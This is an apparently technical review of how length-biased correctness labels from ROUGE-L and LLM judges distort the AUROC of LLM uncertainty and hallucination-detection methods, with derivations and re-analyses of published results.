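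Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader marks an answer right. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If people and the rule accepted the same share of answers, and the 200 answers were typical, kappa would be about 0.62 on CoQA and 0.92 on TriviaQA. So ROUGE-L can work well on short answers.

Santilli and colleagues had humans check 450 full-sentence answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to 150 questions from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Four annotators per answer judged whether it meant the same as the reference. They were told to ignore their own knowledge and to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction.

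The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, followed by ROUGE-L recall at 1.0. Most of the other overlap and embedding labels did poorly. A few showed no agreement, because a badly chosen cut-off gives nearly every answer the same label. The length limit explains this, since hardly any complete sentence has three words or fewer. The best cut-off also differed between datasets, so one tuned on a single dataset may not suit another. AlignScore's agreement with the annotators changed much less with the cut-off.

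The study also plotted the score underlying each label against answer length, for answers on which all four annotators agreed. ROUGE-L F1 was lower for longer answers. The scores from AlignScore and the prompted judge showed no dependence on length and separated right from wrong answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* had three annotators grade 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The annotators were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers, and their agreement with one another was high (kappa 0.799). Agreement with the human verdict was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L at 0.3. The paper doesn't name the statistic for these two figures. It also gives the precision and recall with which each label identifies wrong answers, and only one set of counts out of 200 reproduces them:

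| Label | Answers marked wrong | Of these, right according to people | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 167 | 100 | 3 |
| Judge | 91 | 24 | 3 |

The annotators found 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. Cohen's kappa calculated from these counts is 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge, so the agreement statistic is evidently kappa. ROUGE-L rejected 77% of the correct answers, and the judge rejected 18%.

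The researchers built the sample around cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary answers. The counts show that the two labels conflicted on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. When they conflict, one of them must be wrong, so a sample with many conflicts probably makes both look less accurate than a random sample would. This sample suits the study's purpose of finding out which label to believe when they differ, but the 0.14 doesn't estimate how often ROUGE-L is wrong in general.

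The share of answers that each label accepts on the full NQ-Open set doesn't have this problem:

| Model and prompt | Right by ROUGE-L | Right by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

All the prompts asked for brief answers, and the five examples gave answers such as "Paris" and "Cheetah". For Mistral, adding the examples nearly tripled the accuracy measured by ROUGE-L, while the accuracy measured by the judge fell slightly. The model hadn't learned more facts, so its ROUGE-L accuracy probably rose because its answers were closer in form to the references. Length is a large part of that form, though not all of it. In the same study, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L. This fits the formula, since an answer of 100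 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, needs a reference of at least 14 words to reach 0.3.

Llama's gap nearly closed, but partly because its refusals rose from 139 to 692, and the study counts a refusal as wrong.

Marking refusals as incorrect can also link length to the judge's labels, because refusals tend to be longer than answers that give only a name. An uncertainty score that rises with length will then perform better against those labels, even if the judge recognizes every refusal correctly. Whether that is a distortion depends on whether the evaluation is meant to detect false statements or all failures to answer.

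### How far judge labels depend on length

The plot by Santilli and colleagues is the best evidence that reference-based judges are free of length bias, but it covers only one model writing single sentences. It doesn't show how the same judges would handle a paragraph. *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't rule out some bias even on short questions. Its judge marked 24 right answers wrong and only three wrong answers right. Overlap labels err in the same direction. If the 24 answers were longer than average, the judge had a weaker form of the overlap labels' length bias, but the study doesn't break its errors down by length.

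Much more is known about judges that choose the better of two responses, and they often prefer the longer one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality with two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the longer response was padded with filler. The other kind, with 25 pairs, matched a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer response was more complete. Three judge models favoured the padded responses, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude leaned slightly against them, at −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. In these small samples, the bias therefore varied in both size and sign between judge models.

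These results may not apply to correctness labels. A preference judge can legitimately favor a response for its extra detail, whereas a judge with a reference decides whether an answer matches it, which leaves less room for verbosity to affect the judgment. If the preference for long responses did carry over, judges would be too lenient with long wrong answers, the opposite of ROUGE-L's error. Work on translation also suggests leniency toward long text. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites a finding by Domhan and Zhu that language models mark fewer errors when the input is longer.

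Leniency could also come from the grading instructions. The annotators in Santilli's study accepted extra detail that didn't contradict the reference, and a judge with similar instructions would do the same. Suppose the 20-word answer about *The Full Monty* had wrongly given the year as 1987. It would still count as right, because the reference contains only the title. Longer answers have more room for such unchecked claims. Annotators following the same instructions would also miss these errors, so comparing the judge's labels with theirs can't reveal the problem.

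There is little direct evidence on verbosity bias in reference-based judging. Researchers could test for it by lengthening answers that people have already graded, without changing what the answers claim, and counting how often the judge's verdict changes. Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing any judge with human annotations before using it on a new task or dataset. For uncertainty evaluation, that comparison should report the judge's error rate separately for short and long answers, because overall kappa can be high even when all the judge's errors are on long answers.

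## How two length biases combine in AUROC

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Santilli and colleagues work out how errors in correctness labels change AUROC, both when the errors are independent of the uncertainty score and when they depend on it.

### Splitting the pairs by true label

Let A be the AUROC that error-free labels would give, and M the measured one:

M = P( uᵢ < uⱼ | i labelled correct, j labelled incorrect )

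Let p be the share of answers labelled correct that are actually correct, and q the share of answers labelled incorrect that are actually incorrect. Each pair falls into one of four cases, and M is the average of the last column, weighted by each case's share of pairs.

| Answer i really is | Answer j really is | Share of pairs | Chance that uᵢ < uⱼ if label errors are independent of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
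| correct | incorrect | pq | A |
| correct | correct | p(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − p)q | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that, among answers with the same true status, the label is independent of the score. Two correct answers are then equally likely to fall in either order, so the chance is 0.5. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the pair is reversed and the chance is 1 − A.

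The two middle rows contribute nothing beyond 0.5. The other two contribute pq(A − 0.5) and −(1 − p)(1 − q)(A − 0.5), and since pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) equals p + q − 1,

M = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(A − 0.5)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the factor is 0.6, so two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 have measured AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.62. Both move toward 0.5 and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, but the better method stays ahead. It stays ahead whenever p + q exceeds 1, which means that answers labelled correct are more often correct than answers labelled incorrect. If p + q equals 1, the labels are useless and every method has a measured AUROC of 0.5, and if it is below 1, the order of the methods reverses.

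The paper's main text describes AUROC in this case as "noisy but unbiased", while its appendix describes it as biased toward 0.5. The AUROC value is biased, as described in the appendix, and "unbiased" is accurate only for the ranking, which stays the same on average.

### How much independent errors shrink the result

For the 200 hand-graded answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, p + q − 1 is 0.31 under ROUGE-L and 0.71 under the judge. If the errors were independent of the score, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.59 under ROUGE-L and 0.71 under the judge. The researchers chose that sample for its disagreements, so the shrinkage on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

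Santilli and colleagues call p and q the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Those terms usually mean the share of correct answers that the rule accepts and the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Unlike those rates, p and q also depend on how often the answering model is right. Suppose a rule mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If the model gets half its answers right, p and q are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If the model gets 90% right, q drops to 0.5 because half of the answers labelled incorrect are really correct, and the same AUROC is measured as 0.65. A method can therefore look worse on an easy dataset even when the method and the labelling rule stay the same.

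Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability r:

M = A(1 − 2r) + r

They assume that half the answers are correct, in which case the two formulas agree. On an easy dataset, their formula understates the shrinkage. In the example with 90% accuracy, it still gives 0.74 instead of 0.65. The instruction-tuned models in their experiments answered 92% to 96% of the answerable SQuAD questions correctly. A third derivation, in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), gives an expected shift of (e/N)·|2A − 1| from e random errors among N balanced labels. For 10% errors and A = 0.80, the shift is 0.06, which is the same drop from 0.80 to 0.74.

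The straight-line relation was known before this debate. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent equation to train classifiers on corrupted labels and cites earlier work by Charoenphakdee and colleagues as its source.

Errors that are independent on average can still favour a method in a single run. Ielanskyi and colleagues sampled verdicts from several judge models and found that, with one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judge calls helped little. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, such as leniency toward long answers.

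### One label and two lengths

Suppose a model gives 400 answers, 200 short and 200 long, and half of each group are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so the length-only baseline has a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that the labelling rule labels every short answer accurately but marks every long answer as incorrect. This exaggerates the bias of ROUGE-L F1 against long answers.

Only the 100 short correct answers get the label "correct". The other 300 get "incorrect": 100 short wrong answers, 100 long correct ones and 100 long wrong ones. Measured AUROC is the chance that a short correct answer has a lower score than an answer from one of these three groups, averaged over the groups.

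| Score | Against short wrong | Against long correct | Against long wrong | Measured AUROC | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Perfect detector | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Length first, then errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The length-only baseline gives short wrong answers the same score as short correct ones and ranks all other pairs as the labels do, so its measured AUROC is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83. The perfect detector gives all correct answers one low score and all wrong answers one high score. Long correct answers, which the rule has mislabelled as wrong, therefore get the same score as short correct ones. The detector's measured AUROC is also (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83, so the evaluation can't distinguish it from the length-only baseline.

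The method in the last row rates long answers as less reliable than short ones and, within each length, wrong answers as less reliable than correct ones. It misorders a quarter of the pairs of truly correct and truly incorrect answers, because it rates long correct answers as less reliable than short wrong ones. Its measured AUROC is still 1.00, higher than the perfect detector's.

The perfect detector follows the independent-error formula because its score is constant among correct answers, so the label can't be related to the score there. With p = 1 and q = 2/3, the formula gives 0.5 + (2/3)(0.5) = 0.83. For the length-only baseline, the formula gives 0.5 because it excludes the dependence that produces the other 0.33.

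Knowing p and q therefore isn't enough to correct a measured AUROC. Solving the formula for A would wrongly raise the length-only baseline from 0.83 to 1.00. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method that assumed independent errors performed poorly when the two tests' errors were dependent.

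A less extreme rule distorts AUROC less. If it rejects only one in five of the long correct answers and labels everything else correctly, the length-only baseline has a measured AUROC of 0.55 and the perfect detector 0.95. The two are still far apart, but a 0.05 advantage can change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

### Which way the bias pushes

The same rule lowers the measured AUROC of a score that falls with length. Inverting the length-only baseline makes short answers count as the uncertain ones. Its true AUROC is still 0.5, but its measured AUROC is 0.17, because it ranks short correct answers level with short wrong ones and as more uncertain than both long groups. If the inverted score also separates correct from wrong answers within each length, its true AUROC is 0.75, but its measured AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

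Averaged scores can depend on length when filler dilutes them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity rose with length on Llama and fell with length on Mistral. A label that rejects long correct answers would therefore tend to raise perplexity's AUROC on Llama and lower it on Mistral.

The effect also reverses when the label errs in the opposite direction. If a judge marks some long wrong answers as correct, this lowers AUROC for scores that rise with length and raises it for scores that fall with length. Some overlap measures instead reject short answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which match sequences of words, returns zero if either the answer or the reference is too short. The minimum is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. When the reference is long enough, this rule fails a correct one-word answer but can pass a full sentence,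 which favours scores that fall with length.

Santilli and colleagues state the direction in terms of confidence. If an evaluation tends to mislabel confident answers as correct and uncertain ones as incorrect, they conclude that measured AUROC is higher than true AUROC. Their inequality supports a weaker conclusion. It compares each of the four cases with its value under independent errors, so it shows only that M is higher than the shrunken value. Write D for the part that dependence adds:

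M = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(A − 0.5) + D

The measured value is higher than the true one only if D is larger than the shrinkage, which is (2 − p − q)(A − 0.5).

Suppose the two-length rule applies and a fairly good score tends to be slightly higher for long answers. A short correct answer scores lower than a short wrong one in 90% of pairs, a long wrong one in 94%, and a long correct one in 60%. A long correct answer scores lower than a short wrong one in 86% of pairs and a long wrong one in 90%. The true AUROC is 0.90. Independent errors would reduce the measured value to 0.77. The length bias raises it to 0.81, which still understates the score's performance.

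For a score near chance, the shrinkage is close to zero, so almost any positive D inflates the measured AUROC. Shared length bias therefore tends to overstate the AUROC of weak, length-driven scores most clearly, while the AUROC of good scores can come out too low even when D is positive.

Inflation can be large when the dependence is strong. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example with a reference test that detects half of all cases and gives no false positives. If a new test's results correlate at 0.4 with those of the reference among people who have the disease, its sensitivity appears to be 96% when it is actually 80%.

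### Does any shared bias distort the ranking?

The abstract of the paper by Santilli and colleagues says that they "formally prove that any mutual bias non-randomly skews AUROC rankings". The derivation is less general. It assumes that dependence pushes all four cases in the same direction, and it concerns one method's AUROC, whereas a ranking involves at least two. Under the same labels, the measured gap between two methods is

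M₁ − M₂ = (p + q − 1)(A₁ − A₂) + (D₁ − D₂)

The order changes only if D₁ − D₂ favours the worse method and outweighs the shrunken true gap. Two methods that depend on length in the same way can both be badly mismeasured and still be ranked correctly. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulated comparisons of two medical tests. Differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those of the reference and the other's didn't. Uncertainty benchmarks often include a similar mix, comparing summed scores with averaged scores and with methods like P(True) that have no mechanical link to length.

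Biases can also cancel. Suppose the two-length rule instead labels short answers correctly but rejects half of the long correct answers and accepts half of the long wrong ones. Its errors still occur only on long answers, but half of the answers under each label are now long, so the length-only baseline's measured AUROC is 0.5, its true value. A judge that rejects some verbose correct answers and accepts some verbose wrong ones could come close to this balance by accident. ROUGE-L F1 is unlikely to, because its errors on long answers are mostly rejections.

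Even under this new rule, a zero correlation between a score and length doesn't guarantee a fair evaluation. Suppose one detector separates correct from wrong answers perfectly when they are short and gives all long answers the same middling score. Another separates long answers perfectly and gives all short ones the same middling score. Both have a true AUROC of 0.875, and neither gives long answers a higher average score than short ones. But the first detector's AUROC is measured as 0.875 and the second's as 0.50, because the labels on long answers are coin tosses.

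Label errors that depend on the answer aren't always harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, describe errors that are most frequent on ambiguous items and become rarer as items get clearer. Under some further conditions, the score that ranks best on the corrupted labels also ranks best on the true ones. Length-driven errors may not follow this pattern, since a rule can reject a long answer that is obviously correct. The result also applies only to the best possible score, so the order of two imperfect methods could still differ between the corrupted and true labels.

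### A second derivation, and what it leaves out

Ielanskyi and colleagues also derive a formula for systematic label errors. They separate answers with correct labels from those with flipped labels, which gives four kinds of pair. A pair counts toward AUROC as usual if neither label is flipped, and in reverse if both are. If only one label is flipped, they set the chance that the pair is in the right order to 0.5 "by symmetry".

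They conclude that the distortion grows with the share of flipped labels and with how much better or worse the method ranks the flipped answers than the rest. This partly explains the result for the detector that works only on long answers, whose best-ranked answers were the mislabelled ones.

But the symmetry argument fails for shared length bias. In the original two-length example, the pairs with one flipped label each contain a short correct answer and a long correct one. The length-only baseline ranks all of these pairs in the order that matches the assigned labels, so the chance of a match is 1, not the 0.5 used in the formula. With class counts taken from the assigned labels, the formula gives the baseline (2/3)(0.75) + (1/3)(0.5) = 0.67 instead of 0.83, which misses half of its spurious gain. The formula correctly gives 0.83 for the perfect detector, which ties on those pairs.

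Ielanskyi and colleagues tested their formula on synthetic data with starting AUROCs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 and with 10%, 20% or 30% of labels distorted, and found no practical bias. If they chose the distorted answers at random, as the description suggests, the symmetry held by construction and the test couldn't reveal the problem. The decomposition by Santilli and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a value for the probability in each case when errors are dependent. Neither group analyses PRR, which Ielanskyi and colleagues leave to future work.

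### Shared causes other than length

The algebra also applies to variables other than length. Santilli and colleagues argue that because the scoring method and the labelling rule generally don't use each other's output, any dependence between them must come from something in the question or the answer that affects both.

They give rare words as an example. A rare word is likely to have a low probability, which raises the uncertainty score, and it is also less likely to appear in the reference, which lowers the overlap. A correct answer that uses rare words can then look like a detected error, even if it is as short as the reference. Comparing only answers of equal length wouldn't remove this effect.

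When a language model judges correctness, writing style could bias AUROC in the same way as length. Some methods ask a model to state its uncertainty in words, and Santilli and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that vocabulary or writing style might affect both the stated confidence and the judge's verdict. They are more concerned about using one language model both as the judge and inside the uncertainty method, because the same error in the model could then raise the confidence score for a wrong answer and lead the judge to accept it. They expect the effect to be limited as long as the judge rarely errs.

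Trained probes are an exception because they learn from labels, so they can gain an advantage if the same judge labels both the training and the test answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) therefore uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to label the training set and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label the test set. This guards against errors that only one judge makes, but not against errors that both make.

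Faulty questions are another possible source. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious labelling problems. One asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year. A model may well give different names in different samples, which raises semantic entropy, and an answer that fits another year is marked wrong. That would inflate the method's AUROC. Another question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", probably a garbled "Wild Cat". A model could answer "wild cats" every time and get a low uncertainty score, yet be marked wrong in a strict comparison with the reference. That would lower the method's AUROC.

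## Which published results shrink when the labels change

Researchers can test for shared length bias by keeping a model's answers and uncertainty scores fixed, changing the correctness labels, and recomputing AUROC. Santilli and colleagues did this with seven labelling rules. Denis Janiak and colleagues did it in *The Illusion of Progress* with labels from ROUGE-L and a judge model. Some scores lost most of their apparent ability to find errors, others hardly changed, and a few improved.

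### One-sentence answers under different labels

Santilli and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models of about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answer questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD in one sentence each. For SQuAD, the prompt included the background passage. The seven rules produced eleven sets of labels because the researchers tried several cut-offs and both the F1 and recall versions of ROUGE-L.

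The ranking of the methods changed with the label, and sequence probability (the summed score), perplexity and the trained probes moved most. The paper plots the AUROCs without listing their values, but it does list Spearman correlations that explain the changes in rank. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the correlation between uncertainty and token count. The other columns give correlations between confidence (uncertainty with the sign reversed) and being labelled correct.

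| Method | Length | ROUGE-L F1 label, cut-off 0.3 | ROUGE-L recall label, cut-off 1.0 | Judge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | +1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summed score | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on overlap labels | +0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Naive entropy | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
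| Semantic entropy, not normalized | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If half the answers count as correct, a correlation of r corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5 + 0.58r. By that conversion, the summed score's AUROC drops from 0.79 under ROUGE-L F1 to 0.56 under the judge, while perplexity's rises from 0.38 to 0.62. These figures are rough because the correlations are rounded and the labels aren't evenly split. But the two methods swap ranks, and perplexity goes from worse than guessing under ROUGE-L F1 to moderately useful under the judge.

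The length-only baseline correlates more strongly with the F1 label than any of the eight methods do, but has no correlation with the judge label. Methods whose uncertainty rises more with length also lose more measured performance when the label changes from F1 to the judge, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the eight methods.

The two probes differ only in their training labels. The probe trained on overlap labels does well under F1 and poorly under the judge, and the other does the reverse. An appendix to an earlier version by Santilli and colleagues gives the first probe's training label as ROUGE-L recall above 0.5, but it is given as F1 in the published version's figures. F1 fits the results much better, because the probe's uncertainty correlates with length at 0.7 and recall doesn't penalize extra words.

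The probe trained on judge labels has an advantage when the judge also labels the test answers, because both sets of labels come from the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. But it also has the highest correlation of the eight, 0.3, when AlignScore supplies the test labels, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on using the same judge for training and testing.

Perplexity's correlation with the ROUGE-L F1 label also depends on the cut-off, changing from 0.0 at a cut-off of 0.1 to −0.3 at 0.5. For semantic entropy, length normalization makes a larger difference under the judge (0.3 with it, 0.1 without) than the choice between these labels does.

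### Brief answers from Llama and Mistral

*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L F1 labels, at a cut-off of 0.3, with judge labels on about 11,600 answers from each of its two models. The questions come from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table gives AUROCs for prompts without example answers.

| Score | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, mean of three sets: ROUGE | Llama, mean of three sets: judge |
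|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.520 |

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, all six scores fall, but by different amounts, so semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first and perplexity from third to fifth. Response length alone falls further than perplexity, from 0.934 to 0.634. On Llama, mean perplexity barely changes, length-normalized entropy rises by 0.070, and effective rank drops from first place to fourth.

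Semantic entropy benefits most in the rankings when the judge replaces ROUGE. Under ROUGE, it has the highest AUROC of the six scores in only one of the six combinations of model and question set, while under the judge it ranks first in all six. Its own AUROC still drops on Mistral, by 0.107 on NQ-Open and 0.083 on SQuAD, but by only 0.019 on TriviaQA.

Results under ROUGE poorly predict results under the judge. For Mistral, the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.55 across all the paper's question sets and scores, including simple length statistics.

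The researchers' own adaptation of effective rank looked promising under ROUGE labels, but under judge labels it didn't track hallucination consistently across datasets. They present this as a negative result and as an example of how faulty labels can mislead people developing a method.

### What the 45.9% measures

According to the abstract, some established methods lose up to 45.9% of their performance under human-aligned labels. This figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the score falls from 0.852 to 0.584, and is the drop of 0.268 divided by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual for a percentage fall, gives 31%. The same change reduces the paper's 30.4% for Eigenscore on the same answers to 23%.

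The paper also uses inconsistent bases for its percentages. Its comparison of prompts with and without examples divides by the ROUGE value, so the mean fall in effective rank on Llama appears as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

Percentage changes in AUROC are hard to interpret because a useless score gets 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's advantage over chance shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%, while semantic entropy loses 32% of its advantage on the same answers. Absolute differences in AUROC are the same whether scores are measured from zero or from 0.5.

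The reported drops in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, are even larger. For semantic entropy on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, PR-AUC falls from 0.956 with ROUGE labels to 0.725 with the judge's labels. But the chance level of PR-AUC equals the share of answers labelled wrong, which is 92.2% under ROUGE and 61.0% under the judge. Semantic entropy's margin over chance therefore grows from 0.034 to 0.115.

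### Perplexity may have been read backwards

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.852 for perplexity on Mistral, which is oddly high. Perplexity falls as Mistral's answers get longer, so ROUGE's bias against long answers should lower the AUROC.

A likely explanation is that the researchers treated low perplexity as the warning sign. The paper doesn't give a direction for each score, but they seem to have chosen whichever direction put the AUROC above 0.5. Of the 108 AUROCs in the full results for prompts without examples, including those for the length statistics, twelve lie between 0.50 and 0.52 and none lies below 0.50. Scores with no signal should fall above and below 0.5 about equally often.

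The effective rank result supports the same conclusion. In theory, a low rank signals hallucination. But rank rises with response length, so an AUROC of 0.925 under ROUGE is plausible only if a high rank was treated as the sign of hallucination.

Under ROUGE labels, the PR-AUC for perplexity is 0.664 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. When 92% of answers count as wrong, the PR-AUC for finding the wrong ones can't fall below about 0.78, however the answers are ranked. The calculation for perplexity must therefore have differed from the one for semantic entropy, which would happen if the code swapped the two classes whenever an uncertainty score was generally higher for correct answers.

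If this explanation is right, perplexity used in the normal direction has an AUROC of 0.148 under ROUGE and probably 0.416 under the judge. The change is still 0.268, but it is an increase. That would agree with Santilli and colleagues, who found that perplexity improves under judge labels. It would also mean that the headline 45.9% comes from using perplexity in reverse, which nobody would normally do to detect errors. The falls for Eigenscore and semantic entropy don't raise this doubt, because both scores rise with length on Mistral.

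### Example answers narrow the gap

The researchers repeated the comparison after adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt. The next table shows how much mean AUROC over the three question sets changes when judge labels replace ROUGE labels. (These means come from the full results for each dataset. The paper's own summary gives slightly different means for some Mistral scores.)

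| Score | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.167 | −0.142 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Length-normalized entropy | −0.046 | −0.095 | +0.070 | +0.021 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.070 | −0.018 | +0.009 | +0.031 |
| Eigenscore | −0.161 | −0.066 | −0.077 | −0.015 |
| Effective rank | −0.154 | −0.133 | −0.127 | −0.029 |
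| LogDet | −0.134 | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.011 |

The examples bring most of the changes closer to zero. Eigenscore's fall on Mistral shrinks by more than half, and on Llama it nearly disappears. The two exceptions are length-normalized entropy on Mistral, whose fall doubles, and semantic entropy on Llama, whose gain from the judge increases.

The gap probably narrows because ROUGE rejects fewer correct answers when they look like the references. On TriviaQA, ROUGE accepts 29.0% of Mistral's answers without examples, and the judge accepts 64.8%. With examples, ROUGE accepts 53.8% and the judge 69.7%. For Llama on SQuAD with examples, ROUGE accepts slightly more answers than the judge, 22.0% against 18.3%.

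Comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, however, because the examples also change the answers and their scores. With the judge's labels, length-normalized entropy on Llama goes from 0.617 to 0.759 when the prompt includes examples, which is twice the change from switching labels. Llama also refused more often with examples, 924 times instead of 447 on SQuAD.

The ranking under the judge also changes when the prompt includes examples. Perplexity then beats semantic entropy for Llama on NQ-Open (0.767 against 0.730) and on SQuAD (0.758 against 0.741). Whether semantic entropy wins every comparison therefore depends on the prompt as well as the label.

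### Repeating the same content

In another experiment, the researchers lengthened Mistral's answers by duplicating sentences, which added no facts. AUROC rose on all three question sets.

| Question set | Original | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

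The paper doesn't name the uncertainty score or the prompt behind these numbers. Perplexity is the best guess for the score, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA are identical to perplexity's under ROUGE labels without example answers. The starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, but in the main results perplexity has an AUROC of 0.516 on that dataset, and none of the other Mistral scores matches 0.842. The SQuAD figure may come from a different run or a mistake.

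At a cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L F1 marks an answer wrong if it is more than 5.7 times as long as the reference, which may explain why AUROC rises. If the researchers repeated every answer four more times, the original could be only 1.1 times as long as the reference, so almost no answer except the bare reference would still count as correct. Length would then separate the two labels almost perfectly, and a score that rises or falls with length could appear to detect errors very well.

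This explanation assumes that every answer received the same number of copies, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers recomputed the uncertainty score on the repeated text. If they did, perplexity would have changed, since a model can easily predict a sentence that already appears in its context. The experiment shows that an overlap-based evaluation can improve without any change to the facts in the answers, but it doesn't separate the effect on the labels from the effect on the score. The paper reports no judge labels for the repeated answers.

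### How far other work confirms the results

The peer-reviewed version of *The Illusion of Progress*, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, has the same AUROCs as the August 2025 preprint. It adds experiments on verbosity and ambiguous questions, but no further comparison of labels. It still doesn't identify which score the repetition experiment used, and most of its results come from a single run.

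Ielanskyi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reached a compatible conclusion with different models and methods. *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't cite Santilli's group, so it seems to have identified the problem independently.

Neither re-evaluation uses the exact models and prompts from the papers that introduced the methods, so readers can't correct an older AUROC by subtracting 0.2 from it. Santilli and colleagues think length bias may have distorted the results of the 2023 LM-Polygraph study, but they did not relabel its answers. All the answering models in the two re-evaluations have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Larger recent models may follow instructions about answer length more reliably, which would change how often ROUGE rejects correct answers.

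### How much of the change is due to length

Switching from ROUGE to an LLM judge also removes label errors unrelated to length, such as correct answers marked wrong for using synonyms, and adds the judge's own errors. The drops reported in *The Illusion of Progress* therefore reflect these changes as well as the removal of length-related errors.

Better labels can lower AUROC by less than the spurious gain they remove, because they also undo the shrinkage toward 0.5 caused by label errors. Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.75. Labels with p + q − 1 = 0.5 would reduce it to 0.625 if their errors were independent of the score. If shared length bias adds 0.20, the measured AUROC is 0.825. Perfect labels would then lower it to 0.75, a drop of 0.075 rather than 0.20.

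For the same reason, a stable AUROC doesn't prove that length had no influence. Llama's perplexity has a correlation of 0.84 with length, but its mean AUROC changes by only 0.010. The AUROC falls slightly on NQ-Open and SQuAD and rises by 0.056 on TriviaQA. A loss of spurious signal and a gain from more accurate labels could be cancelling each other out.

The recall label used by Santilli and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Like the F1 label, it fails to credit synonyms, but it ignores extra words. Results under recall are much closer to those under the judge than to those under F1. For all eight methods, the correlation with the recall label is within 0.1 of the correlation with the judge label, while the F1 and judge correlations differ by as much as 0.4. If synonyms caused most of the reordering, the recall results should be closer to the F1 results.

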